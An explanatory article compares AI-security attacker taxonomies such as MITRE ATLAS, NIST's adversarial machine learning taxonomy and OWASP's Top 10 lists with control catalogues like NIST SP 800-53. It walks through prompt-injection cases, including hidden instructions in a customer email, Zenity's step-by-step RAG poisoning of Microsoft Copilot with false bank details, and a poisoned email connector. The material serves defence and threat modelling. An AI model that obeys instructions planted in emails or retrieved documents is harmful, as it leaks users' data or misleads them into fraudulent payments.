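# Attacker taxonomies and control catalogues for AI security: what each is good for and how they are combined

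## What attacker taxonomies and control catalogues are

People who secure AI systems use two kinds of reference list. An attacker taxonomy classifies the goals and methods of people who attack these systems. A control catalogue is an organised list of safeguards that an organisation can choose and put in place and an assessor can then check. The main taxonomy for AI is ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The fullest catalogue for general cybersecurity is probably Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Computer security had both kinds of list long before chatbots existed, and AI security has inherited much of their vocabulary.

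### The basic terms

A furniture shop might use a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. It can open customer records, read emails from customers, and write back. A system like this, in which a model uses tools such as email with limited human supervision, is an AI agent.

The customer records are an *asset*, something of value that the shop wants to protect. A *threat* is anything that could harm the asset, in this case a thief who wants names and addresses to sell. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that the thief can use, and the shop has two. The first is that the chatbot's account can open every customer's record, no matter who is asking. The second is that the model cannot reliably tell the shop's instructions from text in an email that looks like instructions. So the thief writes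 a complaint about a wobbly table and adds a line, in white letters on a white background, telling the chatbot to send fifty customer records to an outside address. This is *prompt injection*, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *indirect* when the text arrives in an email, document or web page that the model reads.

A *control* is one safeguard, technical or organisational. For instance, the shop could make a clerk approve outgoing mail, or it could limit the chatbot to the record of the customer whose email it is answering. With the second control, the thief gets back only his own address, but a thief who has broken into a real customer's mailbox can still ask for that customer's record. NIST's glossary calls this remaining danger *residual risk* and defines it as the portion of risk left after security measures. A second definition in the same entry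 refers to what is left after "risk responses", a wider term that also covers insuring against a risk or deciding to live with it.

A *threat model* combines these for one system, describing who might attack it, how, and what its owners will do about it. A real example is *Collection and exfiltration*, part of the published threat model for the AI agent OpenClaw. Each entry gives the ATLAS technique, route of attack, affected components, existing defences, residual risk and recommendations. In one entry, almost identical to the furniture shop's problem, an attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent send data to the attacker's server.

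### The same danger in two lists

ATLAS classifies the wobbly-table email as technique AML.T0051.001. According to MITRE's *Indirect*, an adversary "may inject prompts indirectly" through a channel that the model reads, such as a database or website. The adversary may hide the text from the user, and may aim to gain a foothold in the system or to target the user. The parent entry, MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, adds that such a foothold lets the attacker carry out further steps. The definition covers what the attacker does and includes no actions for the shop to take.

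SP 800-53 can be applied to the same email from the defender's side. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the catalogue's control AC-6, "least privilege", as its sample entry. AC-6 requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting on behalf of users, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The control doesn't mention attackers or language models, but it applies to the chatbot, which is a process acting on behalf of users and doesn't need access to every record in the database to answer a question about a late sofa.

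The two entries overlap only partly. Least privilege also stops a nosy clerk, who has nothing to do with prompt injection, but it doesn't stop an injected email from making the chatbot insult a customer. ATLAS connects attacks to defences through its *mitigations*, defensive measures that MITRE links to one or more techniques. For the theft of data through an agent's tools, the ATLAS text that PromptRiskDB reproduces recommends that the tools inherit the access rights of the user or agent calling them, which is least privilege. Such links are incomplete. D3FEND, MITRE's separate knowledge base of countermeasures, connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, but its page for indirect prompt injection lists no such object.

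### Why security has both kinds

MITRE's older list, ATT&CK, covers attacks on computer systems in general. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". It sorts attackers' behaviour into *tactics*, which are aims at one stage of an attack, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting stolen data out), and *techniques*, which are methods of pursuing those aims. Ee and colleagues recount that MITRE first built ATT&CK for exercises in which one team imitated a known attacker while defenders tried to notice. The descriptions therefore had to be general enough to apply to many systems and specific enough to match with defences.

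Version 20 of ATT&CK came out on 13 October 2026. For ordinary company networks, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that release list 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 57 campaigns and 44 mitigations. These proportions suggest that ATT&CK is mainly for describing attacks. It had 14 tactics in 2023, and gained one when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the *Updates* (2026) for April. The new campaigns in version 20 include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

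SP 800-53 has the opposite proportions, with more than 1,000 controls in 20 families, including access control, incident response, staff training and the physical protection of buildings. It is useful to people who have no particular attacker in mind. A manager can assign a control to a department and budget for it, and an auditor can check a year later whether it is in place. An auditor can't check an organisation against a list of attacker techniques without first working out which controls each technique calls for.

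### What AI adds

According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), AI needs a separate list because traditional security models, though still essential, miss some of the attack paths that AI opens.

An attacker who slips material into a model's training data can change how the model later behaves. This is called data poisoning. Changing passwords afterwards does not help, because the flaw is now in the model, and it is hard for developers to remove what a model has learned. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) therefore counts poisoned data and manipulated models among the ways attackers keep a foothold.

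Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are a new asset. Whoever copies the file containing them has the model. An attacker can sometimes also rebuild a model without taking the file, and Ee and colleagues note that the usual tools for stopping data from leaving a network do not catch this.

Prompt injection needs no break-in. A spy may spend months gaining access to a company network step by step, whereas an attacker using prompt injection can just send an email. Microsoft (2025) names two possible results, theft of the user's data and actions taken with the user's credentials, and defends against them in layers. Hardened instructions and the marking of untrusted text make injection harder, and detection tools look for attempts. Because some injections can still succeed, data governance and requests for the user's consent limit the harm.

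Attacks can do more damage when an AI agent has tools. The shop's chatbot can hand over the database, while a chatbot that can only talk will, at worst, say something false or embarrassing. In its description of Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one compromised component to others, MITRE says AI agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

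### Functional, lifecycle and threat-based approaches

Ee and colleagues published their comparison on 13 October 2023 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They wrote for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and started from defence in depth, the principle of never relying on a single layer of protection. Their example is a B-52 that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and only the last held. They took three methods from cybersecurity for working out which layers a developer is missing.

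| Approach | Purpose | Value | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: list the activities an organisation must perform and the outcomes they should reach | Organise risk management and resources at a high level; assign controls to outcomes | Protection that cuts across the organisation and helps against known and unknown threats, even as technology changes | Hard to rank activities or to judge how well they cover particular threats |
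| Lifecycle: list the safety work due at each phase, from planning to operation | Give a whole view of safety and security in development, deployment and operation | Catches problems early; draws attention to deployment decisions and later monitoring | Can omit work that belongs to no single phase; neglects what outsiders do |
| Threat-based: list the methods of malicious actors | Understand attackers' motives and methods in order to prepare defences | Deals with opponents who search for gaps; can help society at large defend against misuse | Covers only harm that adversaries cause |

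The threat-based approach draws on attacker taxonomies, while the functional approach uses control catalogues. A paper that called for a catalogue like SP 800-53 for frontier AI found none in 2023. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has since published its AI Controls Matrix.

They recommended starting with the functional approach, mostly for practical reasons, though they wanted all three approaches developed because each has blind spots. NIST had released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after 18 months of drafting and consultation, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley were already adapting it to catastrophic risks. The framework's levels of detail also suited both executives and engineers. These reasons depend on which materials were ready in 2023, so they weaken as the other materials improve.

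They also tried the method on the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made to the White House that July. Compared with NIST's four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), the commitments covered identifying and measuring risks fairly well but had almost nothing under "manage". For instance, the companies promised extensive testing but did not tie the results to any decision about release. The lifecycle approach showed that the promises were concentrated in the later phases. They skipped the threat-based test because too little material existed for it. A list of duties is good for finding gaps like these, even when no attacker has yet exploited them.

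They also drew a distinction that has lasted well, between methods with an "effect on model" and methods with an "effect on world". In the first kind, the attacker poisons a model's training data or gets round its safeguards. In the second, the attacker uses a model to harm somebody else, for example by running a phishing campaign at scale. ATLAS dealt mainly with attacks on models, and its closest match for harm to others was a single broad technique, "System Misuse for External Effect". Ee and colleagues proposed a second taxonomy for harm done with models, with restricted circulation so that attackers could not use it as a manual. Companies now handle much of that harm through frontier AI frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes these as the documents in which firms set out how they intend to manage severe risks from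 their most capable models, and it lists help to malicious hackers among the dangers. The furniture shop is worried about attacks on its own system, so it needs ATLAS and a control catalogue.

The comparison is three years old, and its judgement of ATLAS as limited no longer holds. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, four of which MITRE added after the comparison appeared, the first two twelve days later. Cunningham and Dotter credit one project, begun in 2024, with helping to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies, and MITRE now issues releases monthly. Ee and colleagues had suggested reorganising the tactics around machine-learning vocabulary, but the four that MITRE added were already in ATT&CK: Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement. Ee and colleagues had allowed for this, warning that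 attacks on AI might later become as drawn-out as ordinary intrusions.

### Starting from threats or from controls

Sundar (2026) argues in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* that defenders should first study their adversaries' methods and then build detection and controls from that knowledge. No organisation has the money to implement 1,000 controls at once, and a record of what attackers do helps it decide which to implement first. A defence that looks sensible to its builders may also fail against someone searching for its gaps, and a catalogue written from the defender's side does not show how an attacker would get round each control. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports from practice that teams without a shared vocabulary for threats overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

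ATT&CK and ATLAS deliberately do not rank their techniques by importance, because the ranking depends on the organisation. ATLAS does label each technique by maturity, which separates attacks that have happened from those that researchers think feasible. Each organisation still has to decide which attacks matter to it. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 larger companies in which 81% used ATT&CK but only 57% found it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools. Many had trouble connecting its entries to their products and to the events in their logs.

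The best argument for starting from controls is that a list of recorded attacks is always behind. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplied good evidence of this. For Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company matched 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity to ATT&CK techniques. One state-sponsored espionage operation used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as plenty of medium-risk actors. What made it dangerous was that the model chained the steps together and ran them with little human input, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in version 20, four months after the analysis appeared. (Anthropic could describe the gap so precisely only because it had the list to compare against, which is a point for the other side.)

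General controls can protect against attacks that no taxonomy has recorded yet. A shop that limits its chatbot to one customer's data is safer against an email with instructions hidden in white text, and against new attacks as well. Governance, access control and monitoring also help with accidents, which attacker taxonomies leave out by design. Regulators seem to lean towards general controls. Skeath and Cooper-Ponte, in *Updating Cybersecurity Fundamentals for the Frontier AI Era*, find that many official expectations about AI-enabled threats build on established security fundamentals and do not call for entirely new frameworks.

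A general control helps only if someone sees where it applies. A shop could tick off AC-6, the least-privilege control in NIST SP 800-53, for its human staff without thinking of its chatbot as a user, or of a customer's complaint about a table as a possible route for an attack. Whether to start from a record of attacks or from general controls therefore depends largely on how fast attacks change and how well the defenders already understand their system. Where the attacks are familiar and the main question is which to deal with first, the record is the better place to start. Where methods change every few months, as they have with AI agents, broad limits on what a system can reach will stay useful longer than any particular entry in the record, provided that someone has read enough of it to know what to limit.

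## MITRE ATLAS, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Its website opened in June 2021 with 13 case studies, and MITRE (2021) took 14 of the first 16 tactics from ATT&CK. Security teams already knew how to read such a list, so MITRE had much less to explain. ATLAS also started with a structure based on ordinary network break-ins, and MITRE has been fitting machine learning, chatbots and agents into it ever since.

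### How the entries fit together

MITRE keeps ATLAS in a data file that both people and programs can read. The main kinds of entry are tactics, techniques, sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies. Each has an ID that begins with AML, for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The furniture shop's poisoned email falls under AML.T0051.001. The T stands for technique, 0051 is LLM Prompt Injection, and 001 is its indirect sub-technique (a narrower version of a technique).

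The list is useful mainly because its entries are linked. Each technique belongs to at least one tactic. A case study breaks one attack into steps and gives a technique for each, and a mitigation comes with the techniques it should counter. A defender who has read about an attack can therefore use its case study to find the techniques involved, then look up possible defences. Someone planning a new chatbot can start from the techniques and look up cases in which they worked.

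In the July 2026 data file (version 2026.07), 14 of the 16 tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, including AI Model Access, are specific to AI. MITRE defines AI Model Access broadly enough to include full knowledge of a model's internals, use of any product that contains a model, and access to the physical place where a system collects its data. For example, the thief who writes to the furniture shop has model access once he can send it an email.

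AI Attack Staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model. In one case study, researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of the model that the email filter ProofPoint used to score messages. They studied the copy to learn which words earned good scores, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through. Attackers can do some of this work on their own machines, which MITRE warns makes it difficult to mitigate.

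Tactics that the two lists share can still differ. ATLAS uses Defense Evasion in a narrower sense than usual, to mean avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector that uses machine learning. The July file also still has it as a single tactic, although ATT&CK no longer does. Teams that use both lists have to track these differences themselves.

### Maturity and platform labels

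In September 2025 MITRE began labelling techniques by the strength of the evidence behind them. A technique is *Feasible* if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is *Demonstrated* if it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, or in an exercise by a red team (people who attack a system to test it). It is *Realized* if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

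Search Open Technical Databases is the technique of reading published research to learn how a company uses AI. MITRE labels it Demonstrated. Among its sub-techniques, searching preprint sites is also Demonstrated, but searching journals or company blogs is only Feasible. The parent technique seems to take the label of its best-evidenced sub-technique, so it helps to check the sub-techniques before relying on the parent's label.

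The ATLAS website can filter techniques by maturity, which helps a team with little time. But a maturity label only records that something has happened at least once, so a technique labelled Realized could rest on a single case. The label doesn't show how often the technique is used or how much damage it does.

Techniques also have platform labels: Enterprise, Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. Predictive systems classify or forecast, like a spam filter, while generative ones produce text or images. Reading a company's research papers is an Enterprise technique, presumably because it doesn't touch an AI system. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, the collecting of published models, datasets and software similar to the victim's, has the three AI labels. The furniture shop would want the generative and agentic entries, and probably the Enterprise ones, since its chatbot runs on ordinary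 accounts and servers.

### One email, step by step

Case study AML.CS0026 describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and documents. Researchers from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, carried out the attack as an exercise in August 2024. Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which means it searches a database of documents for passages that match a question and passes them to a model, which writes an answer with references. Copilot put received emails in that database, so anyone who could email the user could add to the material that Copilot trusted.

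Zenity's email had two parts. The first was written like an answer to a question someone might ask before making a wire transfer, but it gave the attacker's bank details. The second was a prompt injection that made Copilot treat the email as a properly retrieved document and altered the reference shown with the answer. A user who asked for a supplier's bank details would get the attacker's account, with a reference that made it look checked.

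In the table, the techniques are from ATLAS, while the last column gives defences that follow from how the attack works.

| Step | ATLAS technique | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that Copilot indexes incoming email | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Very little, since attackers can study their own copy of the product |
| Write a passage that a search for bank details will find | Retrieval Content Crafting | Nothing on the victim's side |
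| Send the email so that it enters the database | RAG Poisoning | Keeping mail from strangers out of the index, or marking it as external |
| Have the model follow instructions in the retrieved email | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Filters, and training the model to ignore such instructions |
| Override the search function | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Limiting what tools do once outside text has come in |
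| Alter the reference in the answer | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation: Citations | Having ordinary software, and not the model, produce the reference |
| Get the user to pay | External Harms: Financial Harm | Confirming bank details by phone, on a number already on file |

ATLAS's mitigations for prompt injection include guardrails (filters on the model's inputs and outputs), guidelines (standing instructions that accompany the user's question) and alignment (training the model to behave safely). Its mitigations for tool invocation include restricting tools when untrusted data is present and asking a person to approve actions.

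All of these mitigations are reasonable, but the case shows that a mitigation can be in place and still fail to stop an attack. Least privilege, the standard defence against theft of customer records, does nothing here because Copilot only read mail that its user was entitled to read. Human approval doesn't help much either, because the false reference is there to fool the human into approving. The best defence is probably the phone call, which accounts departments needed long before Copilot because fraudsters were already sending fake invoices by ordinary email.

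Microsoft said publicly that it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its protections. This was a test, so nobody lost money. The case therefore supports labelling the techniques involved as Demonstrated but not, on its own, as Realized.

### Incidents and exercises

MITRE labels each ATLAS case study either Incident or Exercise. In the July 2026 file, the 55 case studies numbered AML.CS0003 to AML.CS0057 consist of 17 incidents and 38 exercises, so more than two thirds are demonstrations by researchers. ATLAS nonetheless has a reputation for recording what attackers actually do. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, says the case studies "document real-world attacks".

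In one of the 17 incidents, two people in China fooled the facial recognition of a government tax system and collected $77 million through fake invoices. In another, a man in the United States got past an automated identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfies as in the photos on his forged driving licences. He received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits and was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison. In a third, which researchers call ShadowRay, attackers exploited exposed servers running Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines, for at least seven months.

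Other cases are weaker evidence. At Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, an outside researcher found a badly configured code repository. "Skynet" was a malware prototype containing a prompt injection aimed at AI-based malware detectors, and the injection failed on every model the researchers tried. In July 2025 someone slipped code into an Amazon programming tool to make an AI agent delete users' files and cloud resources. The code went out to users, but a syntax error kept it from running. With SesameOp and LAMEHUG, the attackers used AI as a tool rather than targeting it. SesameOp, a piece of spyware, received its orders through OpenAI's programming interface, and LAMEHUG, which Ukrainian authorities reported, used a language model to write its commands.

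The "incident" and "exercise" labels aren't perfectly consistent. Clearview counts as an incident. MathGPT, a public website that used a language model to solve maths problems, counts as an exercise, although an outsider obtained its secret key and crashed the site, and its description calls the event an incident.

Prompt injection features in about half of the 38 exercises. Among the 17 incidents, only Skynet and the Amazon case involved instructions planted for somebody else's model to follow, and neither did any harm. Criminals may not have needed the method, since stolen passwords and malicious software packages still work and are easier to use. Or injections may be succeeding without anyone noticing, or without victims publishing them, whereas security researchers publish their findings as part of their job. The case studies can't settle which explanation is right, and both are probably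 true to some extent. ATLAS is therefore much better evidence of what can be done to an AI system than of how likely an attack is, and a company that counted its cases to estimate its own chance of attack would mostly be measuring what researchers choose to write about.

### The growth in agent techniques

ATLAS more than doubled its techniques in its first four years, and then grew by half in about eight months.

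| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (v2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 (v5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (v5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | – | – | – |

The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes, the November figures from Vectra AI, and the May figures from a copy of MITRE's data file. The extra tactic in November was Lateral Movement.

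Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns AI agents. Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE dates their release to September 2025, though vendors usually call it the October update. MITRE's release notes list a fifteenth addition, a "triggered" form of prompt injection. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, which suggests how quickly its terms were becoming outdated.

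The 14 additions are easier to understand as steps in an attack. An attacker first finds out which data an agent reads, which tools it has, and which events trigger it, such as an incoming email. The attacker may then take passwords from the agent's configuration, or from internal documents that have ended up in a RAG database. The attacker can also plant false instructions in the agent's memory so that they persist into later conversations. Finally, the attacker has the agent send the data out through one of its own tools, so that the theft looks like normal work.

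Zenity's researchers demonstrated most of such a sequence in June 2025 on a customer service agent, similar to the furniture shop's chatbot, that they had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer's history and emailed the right consultant. The researchers used prompt injections to learn what the agent knew and which tools it had, then made it collect private customer data and email it out. Microsoft fixed the issue quickly and those prompts no longer work, though MITRE says others might.

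Later releases covered more of the supply chain, the outside software and data that a system depends on. The February 2026 additions listed on the reference page *MITRE ATLAS* include Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host, in which an attacker uses an agent's tools to break out of the closed environment it runs in. The first technique had already been used in 2025, when somebody published a connector that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark. The connector used Postmark's name, though the company had nothing to do with it, and its early versions were harmless. Once it had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker's address.

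Zenity sells protection for agents, carried out some of the main attack demonstrations, and helped write the ATLAS techniques that describe them. This overlap is common in security, but it might tilt the list towards attacks that vendors can demonstrate. A wider group also had some influence. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for contributing to the project that expanded ATLAS, including five banks, a hospital group and Siemens.

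With the move to monthly releases, MITRE also switched to version numbers based on the calendar, such as 2026.07. Between releases, it now publishes rapid investigations, the first major one being MITRE (2026)'s report on the agent OpenClaw. All this makes ATLAS more useful and harder to keep up with. Gray Swan's *MITRE ATLAS™ Coverage Map* (2026), from a company that sells red-teaming, shows what can go wrong. Published in February 2026, the map gives direct coverage of 13 out of 14 tactics, or 93%. ATLAS had had 16 tactics since November. The same map reports that the company's products cover only 6 of the 14 agent additions, which is more informative than the 93% and a good deal less flattering. (It is to Gray Swan's credit that it printed both.)

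### How NIST sorts the same attacks

NIST has a taxonomy of its own. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published as NIST AI 100-2e2025, classify attacks by five features:

- the type of AI system, predictive or generative
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, such as training or deployment
- the attacker's objective
- the attacker's capabilities and access, such as control over training data or only the ability to send questions
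- the attacker's knowledge of the model and how it learned

Within each type of system, attacks are grouped first by the attacker's objective. In Vassilev's definitions, an availability attack disrupts timely and reliable access to a model, an integrity attack makes it produce incorrect output, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Generative systems have a further category, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system. Supply chain attacks have their own heading.

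This scheme classifies the Copilot email quite differently, as an integrity attack on a generative system already in use. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and only has to get a text into the right database. The scheme has no categories for the earlier research or the false reference as separate steps, but it clearly shows what the attacker needs. This helps an engineer choose a defence, because hiding the model's internals, for example, would do nothing against this attacker.

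The drawback is that the NIST index repeats attacks. It has 36 entries but only 23 distinct numbers, and Prompt Injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Model Poisoning has three different numbers, though the act is much the same in each case. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, says such overlaps can obscure the taxonomy's practical use. It adds that two of the entries, Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs, describe identical attacks with different objectives.

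Overlapping entries are a problem for anyone who wants to count attacks or tick them off. But a hospital that mostly fears wrong answers needs a list of everything that can cause them, even if some entries also appear elsewhere.

The NIST taxonomy includes over 400 references to research and discusses the limitations of widely used defences. The March 2025 edition had only a short section on agents, but on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, which concentrates on agents and gives them their own index. Comments close on 18 December. The draft refers to AI systems as "SI", for Super Intelligence, which may confuse readers of the 2025 edition.

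### Attacks that ATLAS lacked in 2025

Kiribuchi and colleagues sorted attacks by technical method into 11 types and compared these with the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS. Nine of the types had at least one counterpart in the NIST taxonomy, and eight had at least one in ATLAS. NIST had nothing for code injection, which ATLAS covered under entries such as unsafe model files, presumably because ATLAS inherited a focus on malicious software from ATT&CK. Neither included adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker gives a model extra training that undermines its safeguards.

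ATLAS lacked four other attacks. Attribute inference means working out an unknown fact about a person in the training data. Property inference means finding facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain disease. Prompt stealing means reconstructing the prompt behind a model's output, which matters to people who sell prompts for image generators. Rowhammer is a hardware attack in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

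MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, but none of these five attacks was among them, probably because MITRE and its partners were focused on agents. The attacks had enough evidence to be included, since a technique counts as Feasible if it has worked in a research setting, and academic research has shown that these do. Putting agents first was right for most companies. The furniture shop, for example, is much more at risk from attacks that arrive by email than from attacks on its memory chips. But a hospital that trains models on patient records has good reason to care about attribute inference, and would benefit from reading the NIST taxonomy alongside ATLAS.

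### Who uses ATLAS, and for what

Red teams use the techniques to choose which attacks to try and to report what they tried. The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe also produced guidance and ready-made scripts for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to connect these to Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks.

Security operations teams, who watch for intrusions, need ATLAS inside their software. Vectra AI notes that the ATLAS data comes in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information, which monitoring systems can import. MITRE also publishes layers for its Navigator, a web page where a team can colour in the techniques it can detect. Analysts who study attackers use the techniques' ID numbers so that two companies can tell whether they have seen the same technique.

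ATLAS can also serve as a checklist for threat modelling, though it may be new to many software teams. Thoughtworks put ATLAS in the "Assess" category of its technology guide in April 2026, meaning that it considers ATLAS worth exploring but does not recommend that everyone adopt it.

### What a mitigation lacks

An ATLAS mitigation is advice with a name and a description, often including a sentence on how it would help against each linked technique. This is useful to an engineer who has discovered that a chatbot reads strangers' emails and wants to know how others handle that problem.

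An auditor needs more detail than an ATLAS mitigation provides. Suppose the furniture shop reports that it has "generative AI guardrails". The mitigation sets no level of performance, so a filter that stops one injection in ten would count as much as one that stops nine. It also doesn't specify who must maintain the filter, when to test it or what evidence to keep. Two auditors could therefore look at the same filter and reasonably disagree about whether the shop had done what ATLAS recommends.

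The mitigations are deliberately narrower in scope than a general catalogue. There were only 32 in November 2025, and they have little to do with staff training or who pays for repairs. In its account of the Clearview case, MITRE writes that securing a machine learning system should come on top of traditional good practice, and lists least privilege, multi-factor authentication, monitoring and auditing. The researcher got in because anyone could register an account on the code repository, an ordinary security mistake that can be fixed without any knowledge of AI.

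## The OWASP Top 10 lists compared with MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS had 101 techniques in May 2026, a lot to read for a developer who is only adding a chatbot to a website. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes much shorter lists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious security risks in software that uses a large language model, and its Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers AI agents. OWASP has published a similar list for websites for more than twenty years, so many developers already know the format.

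### What the lists contain

The LLM list began in 2023, when contributors chose ten vulnerabilities from more than 45 proposals, according to the news site OODA Loop. The third version came out in early August 2026. The 2025 order below comes from OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*. The 2026 order comes from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a detailed account by Invicti, which sells security testing.

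| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | The application reveals private data |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Models, data or software from outside have flaws or hidden changes |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Someone tampers with what the model learns from |
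| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| System Prompt Leakage (now Hidden Context Exposure) | 7 | 8 | Outsiders extract the model's standing instructions or, since 2026, any other hidden material it reads |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | The database that the model searches for relevant text has flaws |
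| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | People or software act on a false answer |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Someone runs up huge computing costs |

For the 2026 edition, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners, which counted for three quarters of the result, with a record of 7,714 real incidents from public vulnerability databases. Of those incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Practitioners put prompt injection first, but on the incident record alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Invicti repeats OWASP's explanation, a "defense effect" in which security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach the databases. That may be right, but the data can't confirm it. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named products, so an email that fools one shop's chatbot is unlikely to appear there, whatever the shop's defences. The incidents in ATLAS show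 a similar shortage. If a high count is taken to show that a risk is serious, and a low count that people are working hard on it, no count could ever move prompt injection from first place. Its rank rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, which is reasonable when researchers keep demonstrating the attack.

Misinformation was the reverse, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. This involves no attack, so there would be no reason to include it in ATLAS.

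OWASP released the agentic list in December 2025, with 2026 in its title. OWASP (2025) credits hundreds of experts and describes the entries as a response to incidents. The first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, responds to incidents including ones in which attackers used hidden prompts to steal data through AI assistants. Other entries include Identity and Privilege Abuse, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Memory and Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which means using people's trust in an agent against them.

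The list also introduces "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This goes further than least privilege. The furniture shop would limit which records its chatbot can open and also ask whether it should send emails without a clerk's approval. The shop needs both lists because its chatbot uses tools.

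### What one entry gives a developer

Each entry in the 2025 LLM list has a description, common examples, advice on prevention, attack scenarios and links to other frameworks. One scenario in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* closely resembles the furniture shop's problem. An attacker tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data stores and send emails.

OWASP advises developers to give the model the minimum access it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and separate and label external content. It also advises them to simulate attacks, treating the model as an untrusted user. Someone with no security training can read the entry in a few minutes and find several things to fix.

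### Between an attacker taxonomy and a control catalogue

A Top 10 entry describes a weakness or a kind of failure. Prompt injection is also something attackers do, so it appears in both ATLAS and the OWASP list, but most of the other entries describe the application rather than an attacker's actions. Excessive Agency, for example, exists as soon as a furniture shop gives its chatbot access to every customer record, even if no attacker ever exploits it.

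The Copilot email with false bank details illustrates the difference. ATLAS breaks that attack into seven steps, each with its own technique. In the 2025 OWASP list, it falls under Prompt Injection and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and arguably Misinformation. These headings show a developer where Copilot was weak. They are less useful to a security team that wants to catch such an attack partway through, because the team needs to know what the attacker does first. The OWASP list has no entries for the attacker's early study of the product or the victim's final payment.

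An auditor would have trouble with the list too. If the shop's manager reports that the chatbot has "minimum" access, the auditor can't tell from the Top 10 who should decide what the minimum is, how often to check it or which records to keep. This is hardly a failing, since OWASP says the project's purpose is to identify and document risks and raise awareness of them. Other organisations can supply the missing parts. For example, HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, cites prevention advice from five of the 2025 entries as sources for one of its requirements on AI systems.

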